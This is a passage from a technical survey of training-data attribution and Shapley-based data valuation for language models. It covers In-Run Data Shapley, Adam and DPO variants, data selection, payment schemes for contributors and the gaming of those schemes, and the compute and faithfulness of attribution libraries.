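TracIn adds up the same amounts, so the first-order method gives TracIn a new justification. It also makes it practical to compute the full sum instead of relying on a few checkpoints.

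A second-order approximation includes the curvature of the validation loss, given by its Hessian H:

φ(z) = η × ∇L(v) · ∇L(z) − (η²/2) × ∇L(z)ᵀ H (sum of the gradients in the batch)

The new term measures how z interacts with the rest of the batch. When two examples push the parameters in the same direction and the loss curves upwards, together they reduce the loss by less than the sum of their separate reductions. The Shapley value splits that shortfall equally between them.

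Suppose a model has one parameter, θ = 1, the validation loss is ½θ² and the learning rate η is 0.1. A training example with gradient 1 moves θ to 0.9, which lowers the loss by 0.095. If the batch also contains an exact copy, θ moves to 0.8 and the loss falls by 0.18, so each copy's Shapley value is 0.09. The first-order formula gives 0.1 per copy in both cases. The correction for duplicates is small because one update is small, and it applies only to copies in the same batch.

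### Gradient products from one backward pass

Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training many times slower. The "ghost dot-product" avoids this by using the structure of a linear layer, where an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input a and the gradient b at its output. For two examples,

gradient product = (a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

If a₁ = (1, 2), b₁ = (3, 0), a₂ = (2, 1) and b₂ = (1, 1), then (a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂) = 4 × 3 = 12. Writing out both 2 × 2 gradients, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results also gives 12. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the shortcut takes one dot product of 1,000-number lists and one of 4,000-number lists, instead of a dot product of two gradients with 4 million entries each.

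Text has many tokens, so the method applies the formula to every pair of positions in the two texts and sums the results. According to Wang and colleagues, this saves memory when twice the squared length of the text is less than the number of weights in the layer. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the layer must have more than about 2.1 million weights. In smaller layers, it is better to form the gradients directly.

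Ordinary training already computes a and b for each example. The method adds the validation example to the batch, runs one backward pass, computes the products, and then leaves the validation example out of the update. The second-order term needs only one more backward pass, because H times the sum of the gradients is the same for every example in the batch. The table shows training speed for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on one A100 graphics processor.

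| Training method | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| No attribution | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

Computing first-order values thus reduces training speed by only about 7%. (The paper's text describes the ghost method as more than 30 times faster than computing separate gradients, but these figures give 17 to 19 times.) However, the validation data must be chosen before training starts, so anyone who wants to explain a new output afterwards has to use saved checkpoints instead.

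### Values on the Pile

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text for pretraining. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values when measured against the Pile's validation set. Some of these texts were low-quality, while others may just have differed from the validation text. A model retrained without the texts that had negative values reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. They also ran this data-cleaning experiment on Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters.

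A negative value is weak evidence about any single text. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, training takes 500,000 updates, each on 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, which comes to about 8 billion tokens. A typical text was used about once, so its value comes from a single gradient product. The faster training shows that the negative texts were less useful as a group.

Values also changed during training. For a validation text about mathematics, arXiv papers soon accounted for a much larger share of the total value than of the data. General web pages had positive value in the first few updates, then negative value, then almost none. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text teaches grammar and common knowledge early on and that specialised text matters more later. The average value in every domain shrank towards zero as the model improved, so a text's value depends partly on when the model trains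 on it.

The experiment most relevant to copyright tested whether a training text contributes to text that doesn't copy it. GPT-4 wrote versions of three training texts, ranging from close paraphrases to new texts on loosely related topics. For a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band, the most distant version was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. Each version served as the validation text, and the table gives the original's average rank among about 320,000 training texts.

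| Validation text | In-Run, first order | In-Run, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32.0 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292.0 | 20,917.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that some data owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The test shows that gradients can connect texts with few words in common, but a rank doesn't measure the size of a contribution. The original ranked in the top 0.05% for similar topics, yet more than 100 other texts scored higher, and its share of the total could be tiny. Also, because GPT-4 wrote the validation texts, the scores describe how training helped GPT-2 predict those texts, not what caused GPT-2 to write anything.

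### Which axioms survive

In-Run Data Shapley satisfies all four Shapley axioms for the game it defines, in which the payoff of S is the sum of Uₜ(S) over all steps. Every step starts from θₜ, which the model reached by training on all the data, so the payoff adds up what S would contribute at each step to a model that had already learned from everything before it. Wang and colleagues interpret this sum as the total fall in loss if training had used only S, which is not quite right because the calculation never involves a model trained only on S.

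Efficiency keeps most of its original meaning. The whole batch's payoff at each step is the actual fall in loss at that step, so the values add up to the total fall over the run, apart from approximation error. Additivity also holds, so the values for several validation examples can be summed.

Symmetry no longer guarantees equal values for identical data, because an example's value now depends on when it appears in training. In the one-parameter example, suppose the two copies arrive in consecutive batches, and each has a gradient equal to the current θ. The first copy lowers the loss by 0.095. The second starts from θ = 0.9, where the gradient is smaller, and lowers the loss by only 0.077.

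The null player axiom also changes, so that an example gets zero if its update has no immediate effect on the validation loss, even if it makes a later example useful. In the earlier hospital example, A's and C's records together add 0.1 to accuracy that neither adds alone, and retraining-based data Shapley splits this gain equally. If C's records came in an early batch and A's in a later one, the gain would appear only at A's step, and A would get all of it because each batch is a separate game.

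These values suit a developer who wants to know when a particular model improved and which examples it was training on at the time. They avoid the random variation between retrainings but, like TracIn scores, don't predict the effect of removing an example from the whole run. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a leave-one-out effect for a specific training trajectory. This effect depends on the order of the data, but it describes what happens when an example is actually removed.

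### Correcting the values for Adam

The formulas above assume plain SGD, but Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, so their scores are for SGD updates that the model never made. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGD-based scores have a correlation of only about 0.11 with true contributions under Adam.

That figure exaggerates the problem for someone scoring a single run, because it seems to come from comparing separate runs with the two optimizers. Within one Adam run, SGD-based scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects of single Adam updates, although the paper's introduction gives 0.74. When Ding and colleagues also calculated ordinary data Shapley values by retraining, the values under SGD and Adam had a correlation of 0.058. But in Wang and Jia's experiment with CIFAR-10 images, Shapley rankings were just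 as unrelated (0.038) when only the random seed differed. Comparing two sets of Adam values calculated with different seeds would show how much of the disagreement is due to the optimizer.

The correction replaces the SGD update with Adam's. Let m and s be Adam's running averages of each parameter's gradients and squared gradients. The fast version of the score is

φ(z) ≈ η × ∇L(v) · [ (c₁m + c₂∇L(z)) / (√s + ε) ]

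where c₁ and c₂ are the weights Adam gives to past and new gradients, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An example's gradient also changes s slightly, but this version treats s as fixed. The score is then linear in the example's gradient, so one backward pass is enough again.

Dividing by √s can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 1), and recent gradients have a typical size of 3 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. Example A has the gradient (3, 0) and example B has (0, 1). A's SGD-based score is three times B's, but the new-gradient part of the Adam score is ten times larger for B than for A.

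The part of the score that contains m is harder to justify. It is the same for every example in a batch, so even an example with a zero gradient receives it, which violates the null player axiom. In a Shapley calculation for this linear version of the update, m would move the parameters whether or not z was present, so it would cancel out of z's marginal contribution. Including this part doesn't change rankings within a batch, but it can change how examples from different batches compare.

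The corrected scores correlated at more than 0.99 with the effects of single Adam updates, and above 0.96 at every learning rate tested. The fast version correlated at 0.98 with the exact one, but only 0.75 during the first ten steps. GPT-2 trained at 95% of its normal speed and used almost no extra memory. These are good results for one-step effects, but they can't be compared with the lower correlations for AdamW-influence, which estimates an example's effect after the rest of training.

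Ding and colleagues also repeated the paraphrase test on DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, using about 1,000 training texts. For a validation text that copied part of the original, the original's average rank was 3.4 with Adam-based scores and 166 with SGD-based scores. For a text on a similar topic, the ranks were 69 and 233. The optimizer can't fully explain these differences, because SGD-based scores ranked the original first out of 320,000 in the earlier test, and that model had also trained with AdamW.

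### Combining models fine-tuned on separate sources

If the players are a few large datasets, such as one from each of nine companies, exact Shapley values require fine-tuning 511 models, one for each combination of datasets. *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann, 2025) fine-tunes only nine, one per dataset, and uses them to calculate how a model trained on any combination would behave.

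Their method applies to preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses while staying close to a reference model. At the exact optimum, training on source i multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on the reward implied by that source's preferences, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If training continues on another source, with the new model as its reference, it multiplies by another factor. The order makes no difference, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

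score for S = log π₀ + sum over i in S of (log πᵢ − log π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model's probability for a response and πᵢ is the probability after training on source i alone. If the log-probabilities are −10 for the base model, −8 after training on A and −11 after training on B, the combined score for A and B is −10 + 2 − 1 = −9. The score differs from the true log-probability by the same amount for every response to a given prompt, so it ranks the responses correctly.

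Tamine and colleagues turn scores into payoffs using a fixed list of candidate responses to each prompt. For each combination of sources, they take the candidate that scores highest under that combination and rate it with a separate reward model. The payoff is the average rating over all prompts. They can calculate it for all 512 combinations, including the empty one, without further training.

Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested the formula on nine sources from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses, using four base models and combinations of three, six and all nine sources. They compared the calculated preference between two responses with that of a model actually trained on the sources in sequence. The discrepancy was never more than twice the difference between two training runs with different seeds. This is encouraging for the scores,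 but a Shapley value depends on differences between combinations, which could be smaller than this error.

The method also assumes that developers train on the sources one after another and update the reference model each time. Developers often pool their data instead, and duplicating data affects the two procedures differently. If a dataset is the only data, duplicating it doesn't change the optimum of pooled DPO. Under the sequential procedure, the copy applies the same factor again, so the model favours the preferred responses more strongly. A copied source could therefore receive credit for strengthening an effect that pooled training would leave unchanged.

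The values were broadly consistent across the three reward models used with the nine sources, but they can differ sharply when reward models measure different qualities. In a smaller experiment with four sources and a 135-million-parameter model, the source evol_instruct increased helpfulness but had the most negative value for harmlessness.

### Testing examples in the prompt

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) calculates Shapley values without training any models. Each record consists of a prompt and a response, and its players are the 15 records with the most similar prompts. The payoff of a set of players is the log-probability the model assigns to the record's response when that set is included in its context as examples.

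Exact Shapley values would require 2¹⁵, or 32,768, payoffs per record. The first-order score uses only the change from adding one neighbour to an empty set:

score of neighbour j = log p(response | neighbour j, prompt) − log p(response | prompt)

This takes 16 passes per record. It is the height at t = 0 of the curve from the opening section, the opposite end from leave-one-out, so it gives duplicates too much credit rather than too little. Each of the three identical passages would score 1, where leave-one-out gives 0, and the scores would add up to 3, which violates efficiency.

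The first-order scores still ranked records similarly to fuller estimates. For 200 records from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated responses, Song and colleagues computed reference Shapley values from 20 random orders of the neighbours. The first-order scores had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the reference values and needed a nineteenth of the computation. The correlation between two halves of the reference estimate was only 0.73, so noise in the reference explains part of the disagreement. KNN-Shapley values had no correlation with the in-context values (0.0003). With a 9-billion-parameter model, scoring 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset took 9.7 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the time a version of TracIn took.

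Using these scores as data values assumes that an example has a similar effect in the prompt and in training. An example in the prompt affects one response and leaves the parameters unchanged, but training on it can affect every later response. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. On HelpSteer2, the researchers looked for top-rated responses that made the model worse at predicting similar records. They paired each with a similar low-rated response, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed contradictory ratings in 18 of 70 pairs and in 4 of 70 control pairs.

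On HH-RLHF, however, the same kind of score found errors no more often than random selection. A different measure, the average effect of a record's neighbours on that record, did work. Gemini judged 32.4% of the records with extreme values of this measure to be faulty, compared with 14.9% of random records. Deleting records with extreme values and retraining raised test accuracy from 68.45% to 68.79%, in one run per version. This measure can help find suspicious labels, but it isn't a Shapley value of a record's own contribution, because it describes how other records affect that record.

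## Using data values to select training data and pay contributors

A developer who can use only part of the available training data could keep the examples with the highest values. A company that pays data owners could divide the money in proportion to the values of their data. Besides accurate values, selection requires that examples with high individual values also work well together, and payment requires that the values be a fair and secure measure of what each owner deserves.

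### When the highest values make a poor training set

Choosing the k examples with the highest values maximizes the sum of their values, but it can select near-duplicates that add little to each other. Suppose a test has ten questions. Examples A and A′ are nearly identical, and either one teaches a model to answer the same seven questions. Example B teaches it the other three. A and A′ split the credit for their seven questions, so their Shapley values are 0.35 each, while B's is 0.30. Choosing the two highest values therefore selects A and A′, which teach the model to answer only seven questions, although A and B together would teach it to answer all ten.

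| Selected pair | Sum of values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.65 | 1.0 |

The two highest values belong to A and A′, but the second copy adds nothing once the model has the first.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that this problem is general. Without assumptions about the performance function V, a rule that uses only Shapley values to choose the better of two training sets has no better worst-case guarantee than tossing a coin. V has a separate number for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, but there are only n Shapley values, so very different functions can produce the same Shapley values.

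For example, suppose a test covers three topics equally. In one case, each of three clients has data on a different topic. In another, clients 1 and 2 have the same data on the first two topics, and client 3 has data on the third. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. In the first case, clients 1 and 2 together do as well as clients 1 and 3. In the second, clients 1 and 2 reach an accuracy of 2/3, while clients 1 and 3 reach 1. The result also holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

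This is a worst case over every conceivable V, including many that no real learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues also prove that data Shapley selects the best set of every size if V has the form

V(S) = f(w₀ + sum of wᵢ over i in S)

where each example has a fixed weight wᵢ and f is an increasing function. The near-duplicates don't fit this form. A alone beats B alone, so A would need the larger weight. But B adds more to A′ than A does, so B would need the larger weight.

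Data Shapley also works when a dataset mixes good and bad examples, provided that replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers performance. If k equals the number of good examples, it selects exactly those. Experiments with logistic regression fit this result. When many labels were wrong, data Shapley's selections matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. On the original datasets without added errors, they were about as good as an average random subset and sometimes worse. Success at finding wrong labels is therefore weak evidence that data Shapley can choose among good examples.

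### NASH: keeping a value for each validation example

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, argue that Shapley values are still useful for selection if they aren't averaged too early. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate value φᵢ(v) for the effect of training example i on each validation example v. It then looks for the set M with the highest

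sum over v of [1 − e^(−λ × sum of φᵢ(v) over i in M)]

The expression in brackets rises steeply and then levels off, so a validation example that the selected data already covers well adds little more. The constant λ controls how quickly the expression levels off.

In the near-duplicate example, A and A′ each have a value of 1/2 for seven of the questions, and B has a value of 1 for the other three. With λ = 1, A and A′ together score 7 × 0.632 = 4.42, while A and B score 7 × 0.393 + 3 × 0.632 = 4.65. NASH adds one example at a time, always the one that raises the score most, so it picks A or A′ first and then B. If λ were below about 0.58, A and A′ would score higher than A and B, but Tian and colleagues report that their experimental results were not sensitive to λ.

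The method assumes that a training example that helps a given prediction in one training set never harms it in another. On one dataset, even the least consistent training example violated this assumption in only 0.16% of the sampled cases. The theoretical guarantee is less convincing. The paper reports an error probability of about 0.4% for choosing 400 of 2,000 examples, but its formula gives about 50% with the values it lists.

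Tian and colleagues tested NASH with logistic regression on 200 candidate examples, and with BERT and Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on collections of 2,490 to 8,530 texts. In the main experiments, NASH beat data Shapley and random selection at every size. It also beat data Shapley after the researchers added wrong labels. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 examples took 53 seconds once the Shapley values were available. Keeping the values separate requires no extra training.

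These results show that much of the problem comes from how people combine the values. However, the experiments measured accuracy on the same validation examples that NASH used to select training data. Some of the improvement may come from fitting those examples, so a separate test set would give stronger evidence.

### Schemes that pay for contribution

At least one company, Parallel Web Systems, says it pays sources by Shapley value. Parallel, which builds a search engine for AI agents, launched a scheme called Index in May 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Parag Agrawal’s AI startup wants to pay publishers*. It estimates each source's Shapley value for an agent's work as the agent performs it. According to MarTech Series, payment also depends on how valuable that work is, not only on access, crawls or citations.

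Like the context attribution methods described earlier, Index assigns value to the content an agent uses for a task. It doesn't pay for the data that trained the agent's model. The Shapley formula also doesn't specify how to value the agent's work, which affects every payment.

Google has a "pay-per-value" licensing programme for publishers (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). It has paid about 100 publishers based on how much their content contributes to AI answers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. That description could fit either a simple count of citations or a Shapley value. In music, the rights organisations STIM in Sweden and SOCAN in Canada are among those calling for payments based on attribution to training data.

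Paying contributors by attribution score assumes that the score measures contribution, the test set represents what buyers want, nobody can game the score, and contribution is the right basis for pay.

### Does the score measure contribution?

Buyers can seldom afford to retrain a large model many times, so they may value data with a small substitute model. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose this price for a dataset:

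price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines a measure of text quality (25%), the leave-one-out effect on a small model (35%), an influence function (20%) and a Shapley value (20%). The parameter β sets the size of the premium for quality.

The experiment used 12 training examples from each of three datasets, on instructions, mathematics and code. The small model was a logistic regression on word counts. Xu and colleagues ranked the sources by each part of the score and compared the rankings with the leave-one-out effects on the same model. The correlation was 0.986 for the leave-one-out part, −0.042 for Shapley values and −0.932 for influence functions. The 0.986 correlation is mostly between a quantity and itself, as they acknowledge, so it isn't evidence that the price reflects how the data would affect a language model.

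A sign error seems more likely to explain the negative result for influence functions than the small sample and curvature errors they suggest. Their influence formula gives helpful data a negative score, while their leave-one-out formula gives it a positive one. If their software doesn't reverse the sign, a fifth of the score rewards harmful data.

The objection that a substitute model's scores may not apply to the real model is serious, because the values of the British health centres' records changed greatly from one type of model to another. A buyer with a few large suppliers can test this by retraining the real model without each supplier's data in turn and checking whether the scores predicted the results. With thousands of small suppliers, each supplier's effect would probably be too small to separate from the random variation between training runs.

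### Who chooses the test set?

A supplier can earn very different amounts for the same data, depending on the test used to value it. Suppose one supplier's data helps only with medical questions, another's helps only with legal questions, and both are equally good. If 80% of the test questions are medical and the rest are legal, the medical supplier gets 80% of the money.

Even small changes to a validation set can shift data values systematically. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of validation examples and recalculated the training examples' KNN-Shapley values. The values moved towards zero, and fewer were positive. The noise changes which training examples are closest to each validation example. It mainly reduces the spread of the values for validation examples near the boundary between two classes, and the number of positive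 values for those further away.

If all values shrank by the same proportion, each supplier's share of a fixed payment wouldn't change. But a supplier whose value falls below zero could lose its entire share.

Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the values for the two kinds of validation example separately, then adds a constant to restore the original share of positive values. On synthetic data and six real datasets, the corrected values had nearly the same spread and share of positive values as the originals, largely because the method uses the original spread and share as targets. This similarity doesn't show that the correction restores the right payment for each supplier, and a buyer who has the original values doesn't need the correction.

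Data arguably has value only for a purpose, so its value should depend on what the buyer wants. This justifies using the buyer's test set, but only if the buyer can't change it after seeing who would be paid. To prevent that, the parties could agree on a test set in advance or have a third party keep it.

### Can contributors or buyers game the score?

A contributor can sometimes earn more by submitting the same data under several names. Suppose two owners have interchangeable datasets, either of which alone provides the full benefit of 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the first owner registers a copy under another name, each of the three datasets gets 1/3, so that owner gets 2/3. With nine copies, the owner would get 10/11. The copies don't improve the model, so the extra money comes from the other owner.

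Copying data doesn't always raise a contributor's total value. If hospital A in the earlier example submitted a copy of its own records under another name, its total would fall from 0.25 to about 0.233, because C would get a larger share of the gain that A's and C's records produce together.

The proposal by Xu and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their score still ranked the best source first when they duplicated noisy text, but the price also depends on the number of tokens. If β is 1 or less, a supplier who doubles a dataset by copying it never earns less, even if the dataset's score falls from 1 to 0.

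Buyers can remove exact copies before calculating values, though paraphrases are harder to find. They can also pay by leave-one-out effect, which gives redundant copies nothing. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, studied such a rule for contributors who decide whether to take part, given their own costs. Each participant receives

budget × (value with everyone − value without this participant) / value with everyone

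They assume that adding a contributor never lowers the total value and that each contributor adds less as others join. Under this rule, there is always a stable group, which nobody inside would gain by leaving and nobody outside would gain by joining. If no contributor's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, the best affordable group is worth at most 2.11 times as much as any stable one. With Shapley payments, there may be no stable group, but Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar bound on the average outcome for both rules when contributors learn from experience.

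Under the leave-one-out rule, two owners with identical datasets would both earn nothing if both took part, so only one has a reason to join. This is efficient for the buyer but arguably unfair to the other owner.

The buyer can also manipulate the score. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained an 11-million-parameter model on 20 books, treating 15 as the work of authors who must be paid and 5 as free. An independent party would use TRAK or LoGra to find the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples for each of many points in the model's output, and pay the same amount for each example. The developer then trained the model further on the 15 paid books while making it unlearn the 5 free ones.

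| Model | Authors' share with TRAK | Authors' share with LoGra | Accuracy on authors' text | Output matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 72% | 0.681 | 0.674 |
| Extra training on authors' books | 65% | 67% | 0.605 | 0.824 |
| Extra training and mild unlearning | 47% | 61% | 0.580 | 0.792 |
| Extra training and stronger unlearning | 26% | 60% | 0.484 | 0.821 |

The attack works because a model has small gradients on text it predicts well and large gradients on text it has unlearned. The developer doesn't need to know which attribution method the independent party uses. Keating and colleagues also cite earlier work in which contributors exploited the same weakness by raising the model's loss on their own data.

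However, the attack reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next character of unseen text from the authors' books from 0.681 to 0.484, a loss that a commercial developer might not accept. GPT-4o matched the model's output to the right book more often after the attack, so whether the developer gets more value from the authors' work depends on which measure one trusts. The experiment used one very small model, but it shows that an independent auditor isn't enough if the developer controls the model that the auditor examines. Scoring the whole training run, instead of only the finished model, might make the attack harder.

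### Is contribution the right basis for pay?

Data values measure the data's effect on a model, not the work or money that went into producing the data. Suppose a reporter spends months uncovering a fact and ten other outlets repeat it. If any one of the eleven articles is enough to teach a model the fact, the reporter would be paid no more than each of the other outlets under Shapley values, and none of them would be paid anything under a leave-one-out rule.

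Credit could also be based on other grounds. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a criterion under which any use of a creator's data counts, even if it didn't improve the model. Some contributors may accept public acknowledgement instead of money. Pachal (2026) argues in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that publishers deserve a fee for the library behind AI answers as well as for content that appears in them.

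The best argument for paying by contribution score is that it gives people a reason to produce material the model lacks, while a flat fee per article or token rewards volume. A contract could combine a fixed fee for permission to use the data with a bonus for measured contribution, so that errors in the scores would affect only the bonus.

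## Cost and faithfulness of the methods compared

Faithfulness figures are easiest to compare when they come from the same test. In *Bergson*, a paper on the open-source training data attribution library of that name, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested four methods together. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data, and computed the LDS for 50 queries. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18.

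The table puts these results beside the best evidence for the other main methods. For context methods, a query is a response to explain.

| Method | What it scores | Counterfactual it estimates | Access needed | One-off cost | Cost per query | Best evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Passages in the prompt | Deleting one passage from the full context | Token probabilities | None | One pass per passage | Exact for single deletions |
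| ContextCite | Sentences in the prompt | Deleting a sentence when about half of the others are gone | Token probabilities | None | 32 to 256 passes | Median correlation with real ablations of 0.81 to 0.95 on three datasets |
| AT2 | Sentences in the prompt | Blocking attention to a sentence, across random ablations | Weights | 64,000 passes | Less than one pass | About as accurate as surrogates fitted to each response |
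| TrackStar | Training examples | Slightly reweighting an example near the finished model, without the size of the effect | Weights and training data | A gradient for every training example | One gradient and a search of the index | LDS of 0.18 |
| EK-FAC | Training examples | Making the finished model fit an example less well | Weights and training data | Fitting the curvature | One gradient, compared with every training gradient | LDS of 0.26 |
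| SOURCE | Training examples | Training without an example, approximated in a few segments | Checkpoints and training data | Fitting the curvature for each segment | One gradient, carried back through the segments | LDS of 0.39 |
| MAGIC | Training examples | Repeating the same run with slightly different example weights | Full training setup | A repeatable training run | 3 to 5 training runs | LDS of 0.98 |
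| Data Shapley, random orders | Training examples or datasets | Adding a source to training sets of every size | Full training setup | Up to 100,000 trainings for 1,000 sources and 100 orders | Testing each trained model | Correlation of at least 0.98 with exact values, for 4 to 14 points |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Training examples | Adding an example to each update's batch, summed over the run | Full training setup | About 7% slower training | Included, if chosen before training | Correlation above 0.99 with single-update effects (Adam version) |

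Access to checkpoints and training data often limits the choice of method before cost does. The developers of Llama and Qwen release only final checkpoints, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning runs, as Quirke and colleagues note. EK-FAC and TrackStar work with final weights but still need the training data.

### A context of 1,000 sentences

For a context of 1,000 sentences, leave-one-out takes 1,000 passes plus one for the full context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 passes for ContextCite. The difference in computation is larger than the difference in passes, because a random ablation leaves only about half of the text to process. In the AttriBoT paper, Liu and colleagues estimate computation as proportional to the number of tokens processed, so if all sentences are equally long, the total number of sentences processed is a rough measure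 of computation.

| Method | Passes | Sentences processed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Leave-one-out with cached computation | 1,000, mostly partial | about 500,000 |
| Deleting 100 paragraphs, then the 30 sentences of the top three | 130 | about 100,000 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 256 | about 128,000 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 32 | about 16,000 |

ContextCite thus takes 1.6% to 13% as much computation as plain leave-one-out. It is less certain that 32 ablations are enough for a context this long. If the number of ablations required grows with the logarithm of the number of sentences, a statement that required 32 in a 98-sentence article would require about 48 here.

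One pass over a shortened context and the whole response gives the probability of every token in the response, so attributing ten statements from one response takes no more passes than attributing one. A user who suspects one sentence in the context needs only two passes, one with it and one without.

### One training data query or 1,000

MAGIC takes less computation than gradient methods such as TRAK and EK-FAC for a few queries, but more for many. With one query on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while that of the other two stays roughly constant, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. For 1,000 queries, MAGIC takes as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, compared with roughly 60 to 500 for TRAK or EK-FAC.

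TRAK requires a lot of computation partly because it averages over several trained models. An index of projected gradients from one model requires much less, and nearly all of that computation happens before the first query. Computing a gradient for each example once takes about as much work as one epoch of training. For a million examples with 4,096 two-byte numbers each, the index occupies about 8 gigabytes. Comparing it with 1,000 queries takes about 4 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

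The saving comes with a large loss of accuracy, with TrackStar reaching an LDS of only 0.18. SPELL, by Chen and colleagues, is a compromise that shares backward passes among queries.

Data Shapley with 100 random orders of 1,000 sources takes up to 100,000 trainings. The average training set contains half of the data, so this takes about as much computation as 50,000 full runs. Stopping after the first quarter of each order would reduce that to about 3,000 full runs. With 100 orders, the worst-case formula for random orders guarantees only that every estimate is within 0.23 of its true value with 95% confidence, when a typical value might be 0.0004. More queries add little computation, since each one only requires testing the models again. Exact values would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trainings, or about 10³⁰¹.

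### Measured speed, memory and storage

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their library with Bergson and two others. They used Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters on four H200 graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Every run scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens. The table gives sequences per second.

| Library and method | 0.5B | 3B | 14B | 110B |
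|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM, gradient dot product | 613 | 186 | 49.9 | 6.9 |
| dattri-LLM, EK-FAC | 337 | 116 | 38.6 | 5.6 |
| Bergson, gradient dot product | 68.8 | 43.2 | 24.6 | 4.9 |
| Bergson, EK-FAC | 2.9 | 1.0 | out of memory | out of memory |

Most of the difference in running time for EK-FAC comes from compression. dattri-LLM projected both parts of each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, while Bergson kept the curvature matrices at full size. When both libraries used full gradients on a 410-million-parameter model, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds for one query and Bergson took 278. For 16 queries, they took 230 and 461 seconds, respectively. With compression, dattri-LLM took 58 seconds for one query and 59 for 16, which confirms that such methods do most of their computation once rather than for each query.

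Compression also saves memory. With one sequence per batch, EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model used 28.5 gigabytes in dattri-LLM and about 440 in Bergson. The 110-billion-parameter model needed about 476 gigabytes across the four processors.

The 110-billion-parameter runs show that the method fits in memory, but they used a tiny dataset of 512 sequences. TrackStar searched 365 million examples in the C4 corpus, and scoring that many sequences at 5.6 per second would take about two years. Groups of processors can work on separate parts of the data without communicating, so 1,000 processors might finish in three days.

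Using Bergson on one machine with eight A100 processors, Quirke and colleagues could attribute models of up to 72 billion parameters with the gradient dot product and up to 14 billion with EK-FAC. They also ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens, to find which tokens improved its answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-ranked 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This removal test is useful at a scale where hundreds of retrainings would be impractical.

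Storage limits the methods that trace a model's training run. Bergson offers a version of MAGIC whose computation grows linearly with the length of training, but the number of states it saves grows with the square root of that length. A run of 10,000 updates requires on the order of 100 saved states, or about 1.2 terabytes for a billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. In the dattri-LLM tests, SOURCE exceeded a 1-terabyte disk limit on a 7-billion-parameter model. Developers can also collect gradients during an ordinary training run, which Quirke and colleagues estimate makes the run 17% slower.

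### Removing one sequence at a time

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested accuracy by training three models on 512 short sequences from WikiText-2, then repeating the training without each of 50 sequences in turn. The table gives the average rank correlation between scores and true effects, and the seconds needed to attribute 64 queries on one B200 processor.

| Method | GPT-2 | Seconds | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Seconds | OLMo-3-7B | Seconds |
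|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 | 1,137 | not feasible | – | not feasible | – |
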